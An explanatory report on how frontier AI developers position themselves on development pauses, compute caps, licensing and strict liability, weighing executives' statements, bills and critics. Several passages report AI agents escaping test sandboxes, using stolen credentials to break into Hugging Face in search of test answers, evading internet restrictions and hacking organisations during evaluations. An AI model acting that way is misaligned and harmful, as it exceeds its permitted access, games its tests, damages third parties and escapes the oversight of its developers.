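# Where safety-focused AI developers stand on pauses, compute caps, licensing and liability

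## The developers, the four measures and why the answers matter

A small number of companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the heads of several of them publicly warn that the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given odds of 10 to 25 per cent that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes both men in a draft treaty that would stop their work. A safety-focused developer is a company that trains frontier AI, warns of catastrophe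 and claims to take more care than its rivals.

The sharpest critics of these companies are pessimists about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its makers intend. They doubt that researchers will solve this problem in time at the present pace. They ask governments for four measures: a halt to development, a ceiling on computing power, licences before training or release, and strict liability for harm. The developers' answers matter beyond any one bill. Some people who share the pessimists' fear still work for, invest in or defend a cautious developer because they think it a lesser evil than whoever would lead in its place. Part of their case is that such a company will help bring about binding rules, and its answers to the four requests are a way to check that claim.

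### The developers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Its claim to caution rests on a theory about the whole industry, which Amodei (2026) sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, so a company that builds carefully can lower the risk for everyone. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", other companies adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Job candidates also choose the employer with the more responsible practice, and the companies that lost them then take an interest in it. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that this works "almost without fail". He is recalling his own experience and gives no counts or named cases.

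Anthropic's *Policy* page also makes a political argument that industry should not govern this technology alone, because only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. The company lists laws it has advocated for, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It describes them as transparency laws, and the list includes none of the four measures.

In a 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential", while acknowledging that some people thought the risks fictitious. It planned to release systems gradually so that society could adapt to each one before the next. The company also pointed to its structure at the time, which included a cap on shareholders' returns, a governing nonprofit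 that could override commercial interests, and a charter promise to assist another safety-minded project late in the development of AGI instead of racing it. OpenAI also said that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. The statement is three years old and is most useful as a baseline for judging the company's later conduct.

Less is on record about the position of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did Altman and Amodei. According to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, and Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Altman also committed to letting independent evaluators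 into OpenAI, but the essay mentions no such promise from Hassabis. His support for another company's plan is weak evidence of what Google DeepMind would accept as law.

There is less to say about Safe Superintelligence (SSI) than about the other developers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and no other product. It bases its claim to caution on the idea that a company without product launches can resist commercial pressure. Alberto names nobody from SSI among the executives who backed the slowdown, but one newsletter's list is weak evidence of where the company stands. SSI's position on each of the four measures is best recorded as unknown rather than opposed.

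Musk's company xAI is included for a different reason. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He launched xAI the same year. Scher and colleagues report his explanation that the race would happen even without him. He shares the safety-focused developers' warning and their argument that the race is inevitable, so including xAI shows how little a company commits itself to by accepting both.

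### The four measures

**A halt** stops the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for one is the very short *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and a later copy of the statement shows 71,390 signatures. The statement leaves open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would recognise a forbidden project.

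Other advocates have specified those details, and their proposals differ. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants no training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. The leading companies passed that threshold long ago. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members neither conduct nor permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The halt could last decades, until alignment researchers had demonstrated success for years. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

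*A Narrow Path*, the broader plan of the campaign group ControlAI, aims for a stable situation lasting at least 20 years. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the national legislatures of both the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause all advanced systems. During the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end once a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place.

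Amodei has clarified that pacing AI development means only taking enough time for safety work and outside checks, not halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

**A compute cap** is a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a global cap and argued that voluntary commitments from companies were no substitute. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that the training of some models had already exceeded by 2025. Their cap would apply only to new training runs, so existing models could stay in use. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably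 predict a model's abilities before training it, while anyone with access to the machines can count operations. They pair the cap with restrictions on research because better algorithms would let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. A compute threshold, measured in the same unit, forbids nothing by itself but requires developers to test, report or apply for permission above a set level.

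**Licensing** means that a company may not train or release a model until an authority has given permission. The most detailed version among these proposals is ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which the group sent to the White House in March 2025. It describes an independent regulator that issues three licences:

- A training licence covers large training runs, and the applicant must present a plan for managing the risks, with procedures for shutting the system down.
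- A compute licence covers large data centres and cloud providers, which must track their hardware and know their customers.
- An application licence covers products built on a licensed model. The applicant declares the purpose and sector, and approval is automatic for a product much like one already licensed.

This scheme would deny licences to some systems, including superintelligence and AI that improves other AI. PauseAI also wants approval to be required before a large training run and again before deployment, but from an international agency. The Scher draft requires written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility for training runs below the cap but above a lower threshold, and either side may refuse. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial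 superintelligence* (2026).

Under a licensing law, a developer can't release a model until officials approve it. A government's power to block a release is easy to mistake for licensing, but it lets the developer release the model if officials do nothing.

**Strict liability** makes a developer pay for harm however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, classifies the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a common-law category in which care is no defence. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that the model had acted autonomously or against its design.

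The bill is narrower than its principle because it covers only catastrophes that cause at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount and could then recover shares from the others. The bill would exempt independent businesses that only use or resell the model, though other laws would still apply to them. PauseAI's one-line proposal would hold model makers liable for criminal acts that people commit with their models, but it leaves open whether taking care would be a defence.

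The four measures can overlap. The Scher draft uses a cap to achieve a halt and requires prior approval for medium-sized runs. Milder rules can also resemble the strict ones. Amodei's five principles for legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), include a government power to block unsafe models, which falls short of licensing. They also include a possible wait, short of a halt, of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

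### The lesser-evil argument

The case for backing a cautious developer has three premises.

1. Someone will build frontier AI whatever any one company decides.
2. A cautious builder at the frontier makes the outcome less dangerous than it would otherwise be.
3. Such a builder also helps to obtain binding rules for the whole industry.

All three appear in Amodei's account of why Anthropic exists. He starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", claims that a careful company makes the overall risk lower than it would be without one, and includes "advocating carefully for appropriate societal guardrails" among the company's tasks.

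Pessimists accept much of the first premise. Scher and colleagues write that if only cautious actors stop, the others will carry on towards superintelligence. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that governments must stop everyone at once. The premise assumes there is no enforceable agreement. Developers take part in the politics that determine whether there will be one, and a chief executive who tells governments that a halt is infeasible makes it slightly harder to achieve.

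The second premise divides the two sides more deeply. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field even as it draws others towards better practice, and that a company behind the leader can still influence others, though less strongly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, uses these admissions to argue against him. If the best existing practice is still badly inadequate, Mowshowitz argues, getting rivals to adopt it isn't worth speeding up the race, and a company that can set an example from second place has less excuse for leading. Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody, including careful builders and regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. Amodei replies that he believes it can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of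 why Amodei believes this or why anyone should count on Anthropic to stop. The dispute depends on how hard alignment is and what rivals would have done without Anthropic, and nobody can currently observe either.

The third premise matters most to a pessimist. Someone who expects careful engineering to fail has little reason to value a company for its care, but may value it greatly if it uses its technical authority and money to ask legislators to restrain it. A company's positions on regulation test this premise directly, because outsiders can compare the comments it files, the bills it drafts and the lobbying it pays for with the laws that pessimists want.

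A developer's refusal to support one measure does not refute the premise, because it may sincerely think a halt harmful and still press for other laws that would cost it money or slow it down. But it has to support some rule that would bind the company itself. Support can also mislead, when a company backs a weak law that takes the place of a stronger one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, worry that Amodei's five principles could let companies go on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

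### What counts as evidence

A company's published statement commits it in public, usually in general terms. An executive's essay tends to be more specific but less binding. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That is good evidence of what he is willing to argue publicly, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists ask legislators for. A lobbying text shows what a company wants when its words may become law. Conduct is the strongest evidence when the company gives something up, as when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Even then, often only the company can confirm what it did.

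These kinds of evidence can conflict. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, called Amodei's November essay "very good" but dismissed it as a guide to the company. He wrote that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, a draft that would have preempted some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock concluded that Anthropic wants to race with as little oversight as possible. The draft is evidence of what the company was prepared to support, but the motive is Bullock's inference. He also proposed a fair test, which is to write the strong federal bill that the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

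An employee's endorsement of a bill is not the company's position. A researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and the engineer said he was not speaking for his employer.

Much of the developers' support for strict measures comes with conditions, which can determine how much that support means in practice. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models, but it gave no date or event that would mark that point. Anthropic promised to stop if it lost confidence in safety, but the company itself decides whether that has happened. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party, which Amodei has not said. Mowshowitz presumes that he would say no,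 but that is a guess until Amodei answers. Similarly, a company that has not spoken on a measure may support it, oppose it or be indifferent.

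## Halting development: alone, together or by law

A company that rejects a pause may be rejecting any of several kinds. A company that stops alone falls behind rivals that keep training. If all the American companies stop together, none of them gains on another, but Chinese developers can catch up. An agreement that includes China would remove that worry, provided inspectors could detect cheating. A law that orders a halt leaves the company no choice. The table shows what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said about each case by early December 2026.

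| | Stop alone | Stop if American rivals stop | Stop under a verified agreement that includes China | Support a law ordering a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only if it no longer believed safe building possible (November 2026) | No, because authoritarian states would carry on (January 2026) | Expects that it would, temporarily (June 2026) | No: "infeasible and undesirable" (November 2026) |
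| OpenAI | Would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (November 2026) | No clear answer; wants shared standards (November 2026) | No clear answer | No clear answer on a temporary halt; rejected stopping forever (2023) |
| Google DeepMind | No: Hassabis says a pause needs international collaboration (January 2026) | No clear answer | Hassabis would advocate a pause that everyone joined (January 2026) | No clear answer |

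None of the three companies has said it would stop development if its American rivals did, although that arrangement would involve the fewest parties. The companies could not simply agree to this among themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it.

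Hassabis has since said that a six-month moratorium would not have helped, because only the signatories would have stopped. A useful pause, he said, would need the whole world to take part, including China, and somebody to monitor it. He also thought a long pause could do harm. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by its end a lone programmer might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. The few leading developers, who at least know one another, would then have to deal with unknown developers.

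Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to ban frontier development and be willing to bomb a data centre that defied the ban.

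Even the letter's signatories had little enthusiasm for the six-month pause it requested. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate on pausing, Scott Alexander (2023) reported that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for one or another of the positions behind it. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work anyway.

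A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a developer opposes every halt. Hassabis's objections are more useful because they include conditions that a pause could in principle meet.

### Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic flatly rejected stopping AI development, then conditionally offered to pause, and then issued another rejection. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI requires little beyond data and computing power, a recipe so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or government decree, authoritarian states would carry on. Because AI has such great economic and military value to those states, he saw no way to persuade them to stop without some means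 of enforcement.

In the same essay, Amodei explains why he thinks it matters so much who develops powerful AI first. He asked readers, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a national security official might call this the most serious threat ever. Amodei believes authoritarian states must not get such power before democracies do, while pessimists conclude that nobody should build it yet.

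At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he was already saying of a slower pace, "I think that would be better for the world". But he added that an enforceable agreement in which both sides slow down is very hard to get, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

#### The June offer

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026. Most of it is about how much of the work of building Claude is already done by Claude, which by May wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark worry about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions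 can keep up. If a reliable system of verification existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

They set demanding conditions for such a pause:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, must agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.
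- The agreement must specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest of these. A developer can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the equipment has many other uses. Anyone who secretly continues while others pause could also take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that states can verify limits on dangerous technology, but they say such regimes took decades to build and "we don't have that long". A single company could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which company was in front.

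In this document, Anthropic asks for the means to pause and leaves the decision to pause for later. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a centre at Fudan University in China, overstates this by describing Anthropic as calling on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Anthropic's wording, "we expect that we would", is also a forecast of its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

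Critics questioned whether Anthropic meant even that much. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called it rhetoric before the company's expected share sale. The Fudan commentary notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a public offering days earlier. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of racing ahead while asking the government to "save us from... you".

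The timing fits Marcus's explanation but does not prove it. Anthropic did give few details. It promised research and a series of conversations with policymakers and other companies over the following months, but proposed no draft agreement, inspection method or date.

#### September and November

In January Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was proposing one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development around that summer. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked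 computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His three-step pacing plan did not call for a halt.

In November Amodei wrote that he continued to think stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI could bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is consistent with the June document. Anthropic wanted a verification system that did not yet exist, and without one a general pause remains infeasible. His claim that a pause is undesirable is harder to reconcile with the document, which said that more time would probably be good for the world if a slowdown were effective and included a temporary pause among the options worth having. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant an open-ended or one-sided halt and the June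 document meant a short, verified one. His reasons partly support this reading, since a verified pause would not let an authoritarian state build AI first, and a temporary one would delay the benefits without forfeiting them. But he wrote "stopping or pausing" without exception, and anyone negotiating with the company would need to know whether the June offer still stands.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has been less specific than Anthropic about the conditions for a halt. Its 2023 statement on AGI rejected stopping forever, which does not rule out a pause of a year or ten years. Its charter promises to assist a rival instead of racing it, but the rival would still build AGI, so this would not satisfy pessimists who want nobody to build it.

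In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" if doing so meant that people lost control of their own future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this means OpenAI is ready to give up the product altogether, even if no other laboratory does. But the company also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it does not say who would decide that human control was at risk, or on what evidence. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and safeguards that developers must demonstrate before going further, but not a general stop.

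OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" tier for the most dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the company has pledged to pause development at that tier until it can build better controls. The pledge is unilateral, but OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached the tier and when the controls are good enough.

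In the November statement, OpenAI also complains that pausing some of its work in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. It should therefore find it easier to stop if its rivals stopped too. OpenAI uses the complaint to argue for shared standards and does not say whether it would join a mutual halt, with or without China.

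### Google DeepMind

Hassabis gave the clearest answer on a universal pause in conversation with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at Davos in January 2026. The journalist Robert Wright recorded the exchange in his newsletter, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies worldwide were willing to pause.

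Hassabis replied, "I think so." He then described an old hope that developers would collaborate in a scientific way as AGI came near. In Transformer's report of the exchange, the condition covers every country as well as every company, and Hassabis thought a pause would need "international collaboration".

Chang asked whether he would *advocate* for a pause, so this shows more than a willingness to go along with others. It also meets the condition he set when he objected to the 2023 letter, that everyone take part. His other objection still applies. Chips would keep improving during a universal pause unless the agreement restricted them too, and somebody would have to deal with the extra computing power when the pause ended.

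Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question on stage, and his employer has not adopted his answer as policy. The answer fits other remarks he made that month. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said of the shortages then slowing AI that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". By July, according to another Axios column, he, Altman and Amodei had each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI, and Axios found their prescriptions remarkably similar. But a call for regulation can fall well short of a call for a halt, and Hassabis has not since made a statement as direct as the one at Davos.

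### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were especially worried about AI systems designing their successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

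The senior signatories Nolan names include Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan does not list Altman or Hassabis.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it when the time came.

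Anthropic's endorsement is the clearest of any company's, because its chief executive signed the letter and then used its title for his own plan. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the people who signed committed only themselves, not their employers. The letter still matters to the argument about whether a pause is feasible, because over a thousand people inside the industry signed it to ask for the tools a pause would need. Anyone who says a pause is impossible because those tools don't exist can help to build them.

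### The China argument

In a separate paper on AI competition up to 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead of China because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. It said democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is not to squander it. Amodei also opposes selling advanced chips to China, and at Davos he compared doing so to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

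The argument is strongest against a halt that binds only American companies. Amodei estimates that American models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report. On that estimate, a one-year halt in the United States could erase the whole lead, and a three-month halt would erase a quarter to a half of it.

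Mowshowitz thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei does. He doubts that China would catch up, and doubts even more that it would then push the frontier much further by itself. If this were the only worry, he writes, there would be ways to manage it. One is export controls, which Amodei also asks for. The better they work, the longer American developers can stop without falling behind, so Amodei's favourite policy towards China weakens his argument against a pause.

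The China argument is weaker than it seems as an objection to one company stopping alone, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be ahead of Chinese developers if Anthropic stopped. A better objection to a lone pause is the one Anthropic made in June, that it changes which company leads without giving the world a way to decide what to do next.

The argument does not apply to a verified agreement that includes China, except as a serious doubt about whether governments can reach and police one. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary praised Anthropic's June warning but said that even Anthropic had understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology. However, some experts quoted by Nolan favour an arrangement like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and inspection. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei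 praised. The hotline falls far short of data-centre inspections, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI safety.

Pessimists object, more fundamentally, that Amodei's argument assumes the winner can control what it builds. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, building one first brings no advantage, and the Chinese government has as much reason as the American one to want nobody to build it.

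### What a pause would be for

In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

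He no longer uses this argument because he thinks the situation has reversed. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong when developers build AI badly. He thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. By his own reasoning, a temporary halt in 2026 would therefore be valuable, and his remaining argument is that a slower pace could provide the same benefit.

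His view of 2023 is also open to challenge, because he measures the value of time by what alignment researchers could have done with it, and a pause can also give governments time to prepare. Three years later, Anthropic said that verifying a pause would need inspection systems and trust of the kind that took decades to build for nuclear missiles. Governments could have started on those when GPT-4 was the best model available, since a method for confirming that a data centre has stopped training doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

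If researchers learn most about alignment from the most capable models, then at any moment it may seem better to train one more generation and pause afterwards. This reasoning always supports delaying the pause, so anyone who relies on it needs to say in advance which generation would be the last. Amodei has not named one.

### Whether anyone can build it safely

Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", though he accepts that nobody can eliminate them. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why, and a piece Anthropic wrote five months earlier gives further grounds for doubt. In it, Favaro and Clark listed how the alignment problem gets solved, "or not", among the things they were least certain about if full recursive self-improvement arrives. They thought that the occasional misalignment of today's models could compound as models build their successors,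 until people lose control. They also thought it possible that nobody could build and check the tools needed to detect this.

Amodei can answer that these are warnings about going too fast, and that pacing is his remedy. He can also point to the promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Similarly, the company's older account of its purpose describes a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and very advanced AI must not be developed. But the company has never specified which experimental result, incident or failed safeguard would change Amodei's mind, which makes it difficult to hold Anthropic to its promise.

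The promise also shows that the China argument depends on believing that powerful AI can be built safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could do so, even though authoritarian states might well still be trying. That makes sense only if beating them is worthwhile when the winner can control the AI and pointless otherwise. Someone who already believes that alignment will not be solved in time can therefore accept everything Amodei says about China and still want a halt.

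### An indefinite pause that binds everyone

Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. The question, which comes from Scott Alexander, separates objections to a pause from doubts about whether one is achievable.

A developer that opposes pauses only because it thinks they are unachievable should welcome work on verification and back a treaty once one looks possible. If it objects to the goal itself, successful diplomacy would not change its position. Pessimists deciding whether to support a company would want to know which objection it has.

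People can have respectable reasons for opposing a pause. Every year of delay loses lives that AI-assisted medicine might have saved, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In the 2023 debate on pausing, some writers feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce a global ban could become a permanent tyranny. Others predicted that governments would keep extending a temporary moratorium by default. A defender of the pause can reply that an indefinite pause need not be permanent, since an agreement could set conditions for lifting it, as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* does.

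No developer, Amodei included, has said whether they would support a decades-long halt for everyone, like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Anthropic's June document is about a temporary pause. OpenAI has committed never to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, but that leaves open what it thinks of a halt for everyone. Hassabis comes closest, having answered "I think so" when Chang asked him about a pause to let regulation and society adjust. But her question suggests a pause with an end in sight, so his answer can't be taken as support for a halt lasting decades.

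### The stops companies have made

In 2026 two of these companies stopped parts of their work, but they never agreed to stop at the same time, and no outside party verified that they had stopped.

OpenAI halted some of its work after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. During an evaluation, the models broke out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The company deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause applied only to deployment-focused training of its latest models. The company also kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August.

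OpenAI's September pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a finished model differs from stopping training because the developer can still use the model internally.

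Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer but did not stop training as a whole. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A month later it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The most deliberate stop is the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic pushed back the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Fraza, citing Reuters, adds that internal checks had found more than 18,000 security problems that needed attention, and that the company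 moved some technical staff and resources to security and monitoring. The delay applies only to that model's pretraining. Alongside it, Anthropic announced a short waiting period before new models may help build their successors.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. The delay also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic talks about slowing down only to attract investors, because it came eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November. But six weeks is about 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. He has said the start may be delayed again if the safety work is not far enough along in January, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it is.

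## Limits on computing power, capability and speed

Anyone who wants AI development to slow down without stopping has to decide what to limit. A law could restrict the computing power that goes into a model, the abilities of the finished model, or the time between one model and the next. Developers and their critics have proposed at least five different rules of this kind, and they call all of them limits:

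- **A compute cap** forbids training runs above a fixed size.
- **A compute threshold** allows larger runs but attaches duties to them.
- **A cap on yearly growth in compute** lets the largest training runs get bigger each year, but only by a set multiple.
- **A ceiling on capability** forbids models above a measured level of ability, however little computing power they needed. It can be permanent or last until the developer has suitable safeguards.
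- **A waiting period** lets a developer finish a new model but bars the company for some weeks from using it to build the next one.

Pessimists ask for the compute cap. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed versions of the other four limits, so saying that a developer supports limits is not very informative without specifying which one.

### The limits in numbers

The cap in the Scher draft is 10²⁴ FLOP. Published estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the cap, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap. No public estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how far the industry now exceeds the cap.

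Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal law also uses a FLOP threshold, but developers above it could keep training. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, the framework would impose duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the research group LawAI, defends such thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Anthropic's threshold is ten times the ceiling in the Scher draft, so the draft would ban training any of the models Anthropic wants to regulate.

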